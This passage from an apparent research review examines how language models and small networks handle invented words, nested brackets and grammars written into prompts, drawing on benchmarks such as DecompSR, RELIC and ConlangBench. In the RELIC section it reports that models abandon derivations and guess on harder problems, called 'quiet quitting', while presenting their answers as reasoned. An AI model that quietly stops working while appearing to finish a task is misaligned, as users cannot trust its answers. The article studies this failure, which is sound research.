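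The alien words may have done little harm because the grammar still labels them in English. A line such as `LOOP: "v_takv"` works like a dictionary entry, so a model that reads it doesn't have to infer the word's meaning. Removing the meanings altogether would require replacing the category names as well.

### Failing at a single step

McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *DecompSR*, report a far larger effect of nonce words. Their test gives a model a short story about where objects are on a grid, such as "XEX is to the left of XJM", then asks for the direction from one object to another. The answer is one of eight directions. The number of steps is the number of sentences the model must combine to find it. In one version, nonce words replace the directions. These are some of the proportions of correct answers, for GPT-4o from August 2024 and o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April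 2025:

| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonce | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

A one-step story has only one sentence, so there are no facts to combine. The model only has to know what the direction means and, in some questions, reverse it, which GPT-4o did almost perfectly in English. Its score of 0.37 with invented words means that it had mostly not learned them. McPheat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o cannot systematically understand and compose, but its failure to combine two words it had not learned is very weak evidence about whether it can combine directions.

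A rough calculation shows how far unknown words alone could explain the collapse. Suppose GPT-4o reads a nonce direction correctly with probability q and otherwise guesses among the eight answers. A score of 0.37 at one step then implies that q is about 0.28. At two steps, it would read both directions correctly about 8% of the time. Even if it combined them just as well as in English, its expected score would be

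```
0.08 × 0.60  +  0.92 × 0.125  ≈  0.16
```

The actual score was 0.14. We would expect almost all of this drop from a model that composes nonce directions as well as English ones but doesn't know most of the nonce ones.

The results for o4-mini don't fit this calculation, because it did better on longer stories than it would have if its errors about each word were independent. Its score with nonce words stayed at around half its English score from one step to 20. Perhaps it worked out most of the vocabulary on some attempts but not others, and reasoned about as well as in English when it did. McPheat and colleagues ran the nonce version only once with o4-mini, so the steady ratio may be partly luck. Even so, there is no sign that nonce words made each additional step harder.

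### Why the words were hard to learn

The prompt has no glossary. It gives five stories, each with a nonce version followed by an English one, and leaves the model to match them up. For example, "XU is to the absol voure of XJX" corresponds to an English sentence that puts XU diagonally below XJX, on the right. Comparing all the stories suggests two words for each basic direction:

| Direction | Nonce words |
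|---|---|
| Above | eliam, picited |
| Below | meanion, absol |
| Left | unclust, imach |
| Right | writent, voure |

Some of these have to be inferred by comparing phrases. "Imach" appears only in "absol imach", which means lower left, and "absol" never appears alone either. But "absol voure" means lower right and "voure" alone means right, so "absol" must mean below and "imach" must mean left. Learning the vocabulary therefore requires a little compositional reasoning before the test begins.

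The examples also contain mistakes, with three of the 25 sentence pairs contradicting the rest. "Voure" usually means right, but in one pair it describes an object at six o'clock, which is below. In another pair, "meanion unclust" should mean lower left, but the English version has one object over the other. "Picited" means above in one story and north-east in the next. A careful solver could treat these pairs as errors, but they make a low score even harder to interpret.

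The same benchmark suggests that invented words are not a problem in themselves, since both models' accuracy changed relatively little when McPheat and colleagues replaced the object names with nonce words. The models have to know what the direction words mean, but the object names only need to be consistent. In Swedish, o4-mini scored 0.30 at one step, worse than with nonce directions, while GPT-4o scored 0.82. It seems unlikely that o4-mini knows Swedish direction words less well than invented ones such as "voure" and "imach", so something other than vocabulary can also lower a score.

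### Klingon, Interlingua and a dictionary

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in August 2026 on translation between English and 21 constructed languages, or conlangs, which are whole languages invented for people to use. Some, such as Interlingua, adapt their vocabulary from natural languages, while Kotava's vocabulary was invented from scratch. The article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that begins "All human beings are born free" in English begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" in Interlingua and "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf" in Kotava.

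Models with publicly available weights did much better when the vocabulary was borrowed. On a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, they averaged 35.2 points when translating languages with borrowed words into English, compared with 14.5 for languages with invented words. When translating from English, the averages were 21.3 and 9.2. Among the languages with borrowed words, those that appeared more often in a sample of pretraining text tended to get higher scores. Jeong and colleagues found no such pattern for the invented vocabularies, but with only five of those languages, a modest relationship would be hard to detect.

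Jeong and colleagues also added dictionary entries to the prompt for translation into English. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by an average of 9.8 points for invented vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones. For OLMo-2-13B, the gains were 8.2 and 6.2. The researchers chose the entry with the most similar spelling for each word, which may not always be the right one. The comparison is still useful evidence because the same models translated the same languages with and without the entries.

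Further training closed much of the gap. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved on Klingon or Quenya, one of Tolkien's Elvish languages, during the first 16,000 or so training tokens, then improved rapidly. After about a million tokens, it scored 56.5 when translating into Klingon and 68.3 into Quenya, compared with 54.3 for Esperanto. So the disadvantage of an invented vocabulary is temporary if the model gets enough training data on it. These scores are based on shared letters and words, so they don't measure how well the model learned the grammar.

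### When the prompt states the rules

The most favourable results come from prompts that explain an invented language in plain English and give no example outputs. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026) tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama 3 without instruction training, and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, 50 times on each task. One task is to translate between two invented systems. In the first, the ending "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copies the endings will get every tense wrong. The full task combines about 15 rules for words, endings, word order and meaning.

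With reasoning, Qwen3 occasionally produced the exact expected translation. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, because the translation requires applying 15 interacting rules correctly. Searches of several large training corpora also found no relevant matches for representative strings from the prompts and answers. All five models' outputs were closer to the right answer than random strings were, but that is a weak standard, because a model can do better than random letters by reusing pieces of the prompt.

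A harder task removes that shortcut, because its correct answers consist mainly of digits and punctuation and share no characters with the prompt. On a scale of similarity to the correct answer from 0 to 1, the median was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama 3. The paper concludes that models can form abstractions guided by meaning, and presents this as proof that the ability exists, not that it is reliable. The exact translations justify that conclusion for Qwen3. The other models may have represented the rules in some of the cases they failed, since the paper acknowledges that its outputs can't distinguish a missing rule from difficulty producing the required form.

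### What the models knew about the new words

The results look less contradictory when sorted by how a model could find out what the new words were:

| Test | Information about the new words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, GeoQuery and SCAN with invented words | Example sentences in fine-tuning | Sharp falls for T5 and BART |
| Nonce directions in DecompSR | Paired stories, some contradictory | Fall from 0.99 to 0.37 for GPT-4o at one step |
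| Invented vocabularies in ConlangBench | None, or dictionary entries | Low scores, with larger gains from the dictionary than for borrowed vocabularies |
| Alien keywords in RoboGrid | A grammar with English labels | No detectable effect in one model |
| Invented translation systems | Rules and meanings in English | From exact answers to no detectable success |

Models perform much worse with unfamiliar words when they have to infer the words' categories and meanings, but the drop appears much smaller when the prompt supplies them. This pattern is only suggestive, since the tests also differ in their tasks and models. Researchers varied only the information in one test, ConlangBench, which measures translation as a whole and doesn't isolate composition. The translation task with digits and punctuation is a partial exception to the pattern, because the models had all the rules and most still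 failed. However, its symbols are familiar characters in unfamiliar roles, and what the models had already learned about those characters may have made the instructions harder to follow.

Defining the words doesn't remove the difficulty with nesting. RoboGrid's grammar gave Mimo-V2-flash the category of every keyword, yet the model's accuracy still collapsed as nesting deepened. That failure could reflect a missing rule, the length of the programs or mistakes in applying a rule the model had, but unknown vocabulary is an unlikely cause. DecompSR could also separate vocabulary from composition by adding an eight-word glossary to the prompt. This would show whether GPT-4o can get one step right with nonce direction words, and its score at two steps would test composition only if it can.

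## Nesting depth and length in languages without meaning

RoboGrid's deeper programs also tended to be longer, and its English labels gave models cues besides the grammar. Purely formal languages avoid both problems. There is also a theory of how much memory each language needs, so researchers can ask whether a transformer could handle a language at all before asking whether it learns to do so in training.

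### Counters and stacks

Dyck languages are the languages of balanced brackets. With one kind of bracket, "()()" and "(())" are in the language and "())(" is not. With several kinds, each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so "([])" is in the language and "([)]" is not. Another standard test language, aⁿbⁿ, contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". Researchers can test depth and length separately with Dyck languages but not with aⁿbⁿ, where a string's depth is always half its length.

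The dax language in effect has one kind of bracket, which is why counting is enough for it. With agreement, where "dax" takes only "zup" and "wug" only "fep", it has two. "Dax wug fep zup" is then grammatical and "dax wug zup fep" is not. To tell them apart, a machine can use a stack, a list on which it can add or remove only the top item. It adds each noun and removes the top noun when the right verb arrives. This is how a counter and a stack handle the ungrammatical string:

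| Read so far | Counter | Stack (top item last) |
|---|---|---|
| dax | 1 | dax |
| dax wug | 2 | dax, wug |
| dax wug zup | 1 | error: "zup" needs "dax", but "wug" is on top |
| dax wug zup fep | 0 | |

The counter ends at zero without dropping below it, as it would for a correct string. Using a separate counter for each pair doesn't help, because the string has one "dax" for its "zup" and one "wug" for its "fep". A machine that reads once from left to right has to store which nouns are open and in what order. At depth 10, two nouns allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different stacks, and the counter is at 10 for all of them.

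Success with one kind of bracket is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned hierarchy. A language with several kinds is a much better test. Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that one can obtain any context-free language from a Dyck language with several kinds of bracket by filtering its strings with a finite-state pattern and then replacing symbols.

### What a transformer can represent

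The best-known negative result comes from Hahn (2019), *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. It applies to transformers with hard attention, where each attention head uses only the highest-scoring position, and with a number of layers and heads that is fixed regardless of input length. Hahn proved that, for any such network, fixing a small, well-chosen share of the input symbols can draw the attention heads to them, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols. With brackets, the first fifth of a long string can be all opening brackets and the last fifth all closing ones. The middle still determines whether the string balances, but most of it doesn't affect the output, so the network must get some strings wrong, even with only one kind of bracket.

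The same proof shows that these networks can't tell whether a string has an even number of 1s, a task with no nesting, so hierarchy itself isn't the obstacle. They fail on tasks where almost every symbol can change the answer. Hahn points out that they can recognise aⁿbⁿ. One attention head finds the end of the string, which gives its length, and another checks for a b in the first half or an a in the second. A transformer can therefore pass a test on aⁿbⁿ without using a stack or counting.

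Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over positions. Hahn proved that changing one earlier symbol in a string of length n changes such a network's final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With two kinds of bracket, changing one opening bracket can change which closing bracket must come next. On very long strings, such a change hardly affects the network's prediction, so the network's loss stays above the best possible value.

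In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) constructed a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck languages with any number of bracket kinds, provided nesting stays within a chosen maximum depth. Given "dax wug fep" in the dax language with agreement, the first layer would work out the depth after each word, which is 1, 2 and 1. The second layer would then look back from "fep" for the latest noun at the current depth, 1. That noun is "dax", so if a verb comes next, it has to be "zup". The network never builds a stack, because it can look back at the whole string. It escapes Hahn's limit partly through layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the vectors inside a transformer, and it needs slightly more numerical precision as strings get longer.

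Some trained networks do something similar. Yao and colleagues note that *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) found transformers whose second layer usually attended to the bracket that would be on top of the stack. The pattern became less regular as nesting depth increased.

### What training produces

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of memory they need. Regular languages need a fixed amount, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a memory tape. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 networks on 15 tasks to see whether this ranking predicts how well networks generalise beyond their training distribution. Transformers and simple recurrent networks failed on tasks above the regular level. LSTMs could also solve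 tasks that require counting, but only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. In some cases, more data and training time did not help, although the networks were large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

Yao and colleagues' trained transformers did much better, but their results don't contradict this. A Dyck language with a maximum depth is technically regular, because only a finite number of stacks can occur, but it can still be hard to learn. With eight kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, there are about 1.2 billion possible stacks, far too many for a network to learn one by one.

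On that language, they trained transformers on strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. Networks with either of the two standard position encodings predicted closing brackets almost perfectly at the training lengths but did poorly on longer strings. Networks that received each position as a single number proportional to its distance from the start stayed almost perfect on the longer strings. The maximum depth was the same throughout, so the failures came from length rather than nesting, and changing the position encoding removed them.

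Length also caused trouble in languages that look more like human ones. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, built 96 artificial languages that differ only in word order. They trained small networks from scratch on sentences of three to eight words, then tested them on sentences of up to 20. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is choosing. The table gives the range of the LSTMs' averages for the six possible orders of subject, object and verb:

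| Sentence length | Lowest perplexity | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3–8 words | 38.4 | 39.1 |
| 9–10 words | 85.9 | 97.9 |
| 11–20 words | 131.9 | 207.5 |

On sentences of familiar length, word order made almost no difference. On the longest sentences, the hardest order had a perplexity more than 50% higher than the easiest. El-Naggar and colleagues also found that word orders common in the world's languages tended to be easier to extend to longer sentences. The correlation was strongest for simple recurrent networks, which have the most limited memory.

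The longest sentences join or combine shorter patterns, mostly with conjunctions, so they test length more than depth. Perplexity may have risen partly because the networks had learned to expect sentences to end by the eighth word. On sentences of nine or ten words, all three types of network still preferred the correct case marker to a wrong one about 97% of the time, but they rejected a verb that can't take an object only 77–85% of the time. A separate test put one relative clause inside another, but its sentences were also longer than any in training. Common word orders gave no significant advantage in that test, perhaps because the networks had not learned the construction at all.

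### Deep strings and flat strings

The most direct comparison of depth with length comes from Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*. They trained a small transformer on strings from this grammar, where the percentages show how often each rule applies:

```
L0 → ( L1 )   70%        L0 → L0 L0   30%
L1 → ( L1 )   80%        L1 → a       20%
```

A typical string is "((a))(a)", a row of groups that each have an "a" in the middle. After the network reached a very low loss, Schulz and colleagues tested it on flat and nested contexts of increasing length. In flat contexts such as "(a)(a)(a)", its predictions stayed close to the correct probabilities however long the context became. In nested contexts such as "((((", the error grew with depth. Putting other material first made almost no difference, even when that material was ungrammatical.

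After any number of opening brackets, the grammar gives the same probabilities, 80% for another opening bracket and 20% for "a". A network that used only the last symbol would therefore have been exactly right at every depth. The test shows that depth affected the network's prediction when it shouldn't have, but not that the network lost count, because the prediction didn't yet require counting.

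The rarity of the whole string can't explain this either. About one group in 650 starts with at least 30 opening brackets. Ten "(a)" groups in a row also have 30 symbols, but ten consecutive groups would all be "(a)" only about once in ten million times. Depth therefore did more harm than length in this network, though the cause may have been the long run of identical symbols, since every short stretch of "(a)(a)(a)" is common in training and a run of 50 brackets is not.

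Schulz and colleagues suspect that a network of this size could represent the grammar even when nesting is very deep, but that training fails to find the right weights. Yao and colleagues' construction, which also has two layers, makes this plausible.

Schulz and colleagues report a similar pattern in GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI model from late 2025. It solved all five of their long sums of shallow arithmetic expressions but only two of five expressions nested seven deep. With so few items, a gap this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The deep expressions also involve harder arithmetic. In the paper's examples, the long sum equals 707449/1260 and the nested expression equals 892410719/448320600. The reasoning version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, solved all ten, although it may have used a calculator.

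There is therefore only limited evidence that nesting depth hurts performance beyond the effect of length. It comes mainly from this tiny network, with some support from English, where an extra level of nesting hurt Chinchilla's performance more than extra phrases did. The evidence that length alone can make a network fail is much stronger.

### What a low loss leaves out

Schulz and colleagues' network could have a low loss and still fail because loss is an average. They prove that a model's excess loss on a grammar is the sum of its excess losses on the grammar's parts, each weighted by how often it occurs. The same reasoning applies to depth. In their bracket grammar, only about 1.2% of groups are more than 20 deep, and about one in 70,000 is more than 50 deep. A network could perform very badly beyond depth 50 with hardly any effect on its loss.

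Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught invented languages to 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, by training them further on example strings or by putting the strings in the prompt. With more examples, the models' loss fell on new grammatical strings, but also on ungrammatical strings one edit away from grammatical ones. The researchers therefore measured how well a model's loss separates the two kinds of string, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

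After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, all the models scored above 0.99. With at most 32 examples in the prompt, the averages ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models. Prompting worked worst when the language used tokens that had barely occurred in the model's pretraining. Fine-tuning generally scored higher than prompting even with the same number of examples, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules. Both methods then did well only on the language closest to the original.

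Testing whether a model can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings is better than measuring loss alone, but a high score doesn't show that the model learned the hierarchy. In the main grammar, the lowest rules produce only six groups of digits: 987, 87, 65, 645, 31 and 123. Any single edit that makes a string ungrammatical also breaks one of these groups. A model could reject every such string by knowing the six groups, without knowing how the higher rules arrange them. The grammar also isn't recursive, so these results don't show how models handle greater depth.

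### Learning a fixed number of levels

Networks can learn hierarchies from examples. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, studied random grammars in which every sentence has the same number of levels. Each symbol becomes two or three symbols at the next level down, so sentences vary in length but not in depth. The network has to identify the symbol at the top of the tree from a sentence with no markers of the boundaries between phrases.

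Their explanation starts at the bottom. If two neighbouring words come from the same parent, the pair carries information about the symbol at the top. Different pairs with the same parent carry the same information, so a learner can group them and treat each group as a new symbol. It then repeats the process one level up. Parley and colleagues prove that an explicit algorithm can recover the rules this way when the vocabulary is very large. They conjecture that deep networks need about as many examples as the algorithm:

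```
examples ≈ (2 / p²)^(L−1) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)
```

Here L is the number of levels, v is the number of symbols at each level, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of rules per symbol that produce two and three symbols. The probability of using a two-symbol rule is p. If p is one half and m₂ is 4, each extra level multiplies the number of examples required by 32, but the length of a typical sentence by only 2.5. Convolutional networks and transformers both followed the predicted pattern in tests with two and three levels.

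Parley and colleagues also cite recent work showing that transformers can recognise context-free languages. This needn't conflict with Hahn's limits, which apply only if the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows. The recent work doesn't address how training finds a solution or how much data it needs, which are the questions Parley and colleagues try to answer.

In Parley and colleagues' grammars, each level has its own symbols and rules, so what a network learns about one level doesn't help it with the next. A recursive rule would allow such reuse, but they leave recursion to future work. Their results show that training can produce a hierarchy of fixed depth, though each level requires a lot of data. They don't show whether a network trained on two levels that follow the same rule would generalise to a third without more examples.

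### A fresh context for each subtask

One way to make a network reuse a rule is to restrict what it can read. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained transformers on nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. The network works from the inside out, so double(2) gives 4, square(4) gives 6, and the answer is 7. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the network writes all of this into one growing text, which it can read in full. In a recursive language model, each subtask opens a fresh context that contains only that subtask, and only the answer goes back to the context that called it. (The term also covers systems in which a large model calls itself on parts of a long prompt.)

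Both versions used the same six-layer design and the same expressions, and both were almost perfect on new examples of familiar length. On longer calculations, they came apart. The table gives accuracy by the length of the full written calculation, as a multiple of the 595-token limit in training:

| Length | One growing text | Fresh context for each subtask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
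| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

At twice the training length, the ordinary network did no better than guessing a digit, which would be right about 10% of the time. Its accuracy also fell, though more gradually, on calculations nested more deeply than those in training, while the recursive model's stayed high. The recursive model's accuracy declined only on the longest calculations, where some subtasks were longer than any in training.

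Both networks had learned from calculations that showed every step, but only the recursive model could handle greater depths than it had seen in training. It has an important advantage, because the program that runs it keeps track of unfinished subtasks, as the stack did in Delétang and colleagues' successful networks. The recursive model decides for itself where to split the phrase, after seeing many examples, whereas in Willkomm and colleagues' test on chains of rules the researchers had to decide. It has evidently learned the local rules well enough to apply them at new depths, which suggests that much of the ordinary network's trouble came from finding the relevant part of a long text.

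Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary transformer could imitate the recursive model with only slightly more layers and parameters. They think it fails to because training favours simple rules, and a simple rule that fits the training data may be the wrong one. For example, a network might have to recognise zeros followed by an equal number of ones, after training on every binary string of up to four digits. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits this training set perfectly and may be simpler than the real rule, but it wrongly rejects every longer string that has the pattern.

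To test whether networks learn such rules, they planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. The ordinary network scored 100% on new examples where this still held. When the researchers broke the connection, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value as its answer in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, scored 87.3%. In another experiment, the right answer depended during training on whether its position in the text was odd or even, and the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 9.7%.

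Because the researchers planted these shortcuts, the experiments don't show what the ordinary network relied on when it failed on longer calculations. They do show that near-perfect performance on the training distribution is evidence only against rules that give different answers on that distribution. It did not distinguish the intended rule from the planted shortcuts, which also performed well there.

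## Applying a grammar written out in the prompt

A network that learns from examples can settle on a rule that fits its training data but is still wrong, as Yang and colleagues showed by planting shortcuts. Writing the grammar in the prompt removes that problem. The model only has to apply the rules, so too few examples can't explain a failure. Li and colleagues, whose RoboGrid test gave models a grammar with alien keywords, note that software agents need this skill because prompts often define the exact format their commands must follow. The most basic question about a grammar is whether it generates a given string. A standard procedure always answers this correctly, and the computation it needs indicates how much work a model should be doing.

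### Filling in a table

The procedure finds every category that can produce each stretch of the string, starting with single words and moving on to longer stretches. It requires rules that turn a category into either one word or exactly two categories. The dax language's rule S → N S V has three categories on the right, so we split it in two with a helper category, X:

```
S → N V      S → N X      X → S V      S → S S
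N → dax, wug              V → fep, zup
```

This is the completed table for "dax wug fep zup". Each column is for stretches that start at that word, and a dash means that no category produces the stretch:

| Length of stretch | dax | wug | fep | zup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | N | N | V | V |
| 2 words | – | S | – | |
| 3 words | – | X | | |
| 4 words | S | | | |

The word rules fill the first row. In the second row, "wug fep" is a noun and a verb, so S → N V applies, but no rule produces the two nouns "dax wug" or the two verbs "fep zup". A three-word stretch can split in two places. "Wug fep zup" splits into "wug fep", which is an S, and "zup", which is a V, so X → S V applies. Neither split of "dax wug fep" works. The whole string splits into "dax", an N, and "wug fep zup", an X, which together make an S, so the string is grammatical. If the last cell had no S, that would prove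 that no derivation exists.

Once the parser has recorded the inner clause, "wug fep", as an S, it can use that S inside a larger clause without analysing the words again.

A string of length ℓ has (ℓ³ − ℓ)/6 splits to consider, which is 10 for four words, 560 for 15 and 20,825 for 50. At each split, the parser may have to try every two-category rule, so the work grows in proportion to

```
G × ℓ³
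```

where G is the number of rules. Doubling the grammar doubles the work, but doubling the length multiplies it by about eight. With 500 two-category rules and 50 words, the parser needs at most about ten million checks, which is trivial for a computer. A language model has to do much of the work in writing. According to the theory that Petty and colleagues cite, a transformer that writes out its steps can solve every case in principle, but the number of steps must grow at least as fast as G × ℓ^1.7.

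### Two hundred random grammars

Petty and colleagues built RELIC, their benchmark of yes-or-no questions, around this task. In their smallest example, the grammar generates "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The test uses 200 random grammars, each with up to 500 two-category rules and up to 500 word rules. Category names such as "NT97" are as uninformative as the words, so a model can't rely on English labels as it could in RoboGrid.

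For each grammar, the researchers aimed for ten grammatical and ten ungrammatical strings of every length up to 50. To get ungrammatical strings, they put the grammar's words in random order and discarded any result that the grammar allowed. The prompt contains no example answers and lets the model reason in any way it likes. They tested eight models in spring 2025, and the July 2026 journal version of the paper still reports those scores:

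| Model | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% |

The bottom three scores are no different from guessing. The conditions were not quite equal, because the researchers ran these three models on their own hardware and capped their answers at 4,096 tokens, or 2,048 for the DeepSeek model, while the OpenAI models had no such cap. These limits are very low for a model that reasons in writing.

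Some of the scores reflect a bias towards one answer. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered yes more often as strings got longer, and almost always at 50 symbols. GPT-4.1 answered no to most strings of every length. Because the scoring is balanced, neither bias alone can produce a score above 50%.

The number of two-category rules was the best predictor of failure, and every model scored at or below chance as that number approached 500. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most steeply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. The same grammars and strings were hard for most of the models, even among models of similar size, so model size doesn't account for all of the difficulty.

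Scores near chance on the largest problems are weak evidence about whether a model has the right procedure. Under the pⁿ model, a language model that handled each split correctly with probability 0.9999 would get through all 20,825 splits without a mistake only about 12% of the time. Its accuracy would be higher, because many mistakes would not affect the final answer. The text the models wrote before answering is better evidence.

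### From derivations to guesses

On small problems, the models often applied the grammar correctly. Given the string "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4", GPT-4.1 mini listed the possible splits, applied the recursive rule NT5 → NT0 NT5 three times, ignored the irrelevant rules and found a complete derivation. The model did use a recursive rule that it had just read, but this kind of recursion is easy because each new NT5 comes at the end of the previous one, like the nested clauses in COGS.

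On larger problems, the models' reasoning relied increasingly on irrelevant features, such as the length of the string or the number of ways to produce one of its words. To measure this, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. Its classifications matched human judgments on 83% of 62 sampled responses. The share of responses with an attempt at a full derivation, or at a proof that none exists, peaked at short lengths and then fell quickly.

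Some of the reasoning was bad even on trivial problems. RELIC's start symbol always turns into two categories, so a one-word string can never be grammatical. When the DeepSeek model received the single word "t136", it explored irrelevant derivations with other words and accepted the string. It rejected another string for not containing "t27", a word that wasn't in the grammar. That string happened to be ungrammatical, so the answer counted as correct.

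The correct procedure requires much more work on longer strings, but the number of reasoning tokens the models wrote grew too slowly, peaked at roughly 10% of their limits and then fell. The peak came at about the length where the GPT-4.1 models stopped attempting derivations, which suggests that the token count fell because the models had started guessing, which takes less writing than a derivation.

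OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts rose and fell in the same way. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switch to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". The evidence is indirect, because a valid shortcut would also shorten the reasoning. In the dax language, for instance, you can reject any string that begins with a verb, however long it is. But models using valid shortcuts would have stayed accurate, and these models did not.

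Lack of output space can't explain why the trouble starts so early. If each split took ten tokens to write out, a complete table for 15 symbols would need about 5,600 tokens, and *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* lists an output limit of 100,000 tokens for o3. A table for 50 symbols would need more than 200,000 tokens, so on the longest strings o3 would have had to find a shorter method or fail.

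*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found the same rise and fall in reasoning models solving puzzles. Their reasoning became shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, although most were well below their length limit. A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the models chose to keep their answers short, and noted that some wrote that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long". This is good evidence that the models cut their answers short, but it doesn't show that they would have succeeded if they had continued.

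It is not clear why training would produce this behaviour. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so training that rewards only correct final answers may do little to encourage a long derivation that will probably contain a mistake.

More recent models still do this on some tasks. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts at mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average length fell from 101,700 to 73,900 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.6, however, wrote slightly more at the hardest level than at the easiest, counting all its attempts rather than only the failed ones.

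### Training on answers alone

To test whether the small models had misunderstood the task, Petty and colleagues trained the two Gemma models further on 100 of the grammars, using the RELIC prompt followed by the correct answer. Over five runs of each model, accuracy on held-out problems did not change significantly. They conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle.

The result seems right but not very surprising. The training answers were only yes or no, so the models learned to respond immediately and had no example of a derivation to learn from. No transformer that answers immediately can recognise every context-free language, unless two classes of problem that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same. Petty and colleagues suggest that training on full derivations might work better.

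*Reasoning Core* (2025) introduced a generator of symbolic problems, some of which ask for a string's parse tree or whether a grammar can parse the string. *Reasoning Core* (2026) reported that adding problems from an expanded version to a model's training consistently improved the model's reasoning. The improvement was on other reasoning tests, so it doesn't show that the same training would fix the failures on RELIC.

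### Do the models have a reliable procedure?

Petty and colleagues think the models can work out how to solve these problems but stop applying the method when the problems get hard. The models often describe a sound strategy, carry it out on small grammars and then abandon it with most of their token budget unused. If these are failures of performance, getting a model to keep applying its strategy should recover much of the lost accuracy.

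A more sceptical reading is that the models never had a reliable procedure. They may have a description of one and be able to follow it for only a few steps, which would be enough for a short string and a small grammar. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that some responses GPT-5 classified as derivations may contain errors that make them invalid, so the fall in the number of derivations could understate how often the procedure fails.

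In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested models on finite automata, simple machines that read a string while moving between a fixed number of states. The models answered every factual question correctly and solved 84–90% of the construction problems taken from public sources. On new construction problems, accuracy fell by 30–64%, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the errors. This isn't direct evidence about RELIC, because designing a machine is harder than applying a given grammar, but it does show that a model's correct explanation of a procedure is weak evidence that it can carry out the procedure.

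*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* favours the first reading. In it, DeepSeek V3.1 graded the wrong answers of seven models, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. All seven scored higher for understanding the terminology than for applying the rules, and the paper concludes that the models understand the task but fail to execute it. But both readings predict these grades, because a model that has a sound procedure but slips and a model that has no sound procedure would both lose marks for applying the rules.

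Models can also fail without giving up early. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000 as logic puzzles got harder, but GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest.

At least the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, abandon a method they can use, which partly supports the first reading. But RELIC doesn't establish that the method would have worked if they had continued. Most likely, models can apply an unfamiliar grammar reliably over a short derivation but not over a long search, and often switch to guessing well before they reach their limit.

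### GPT-5 as a translator

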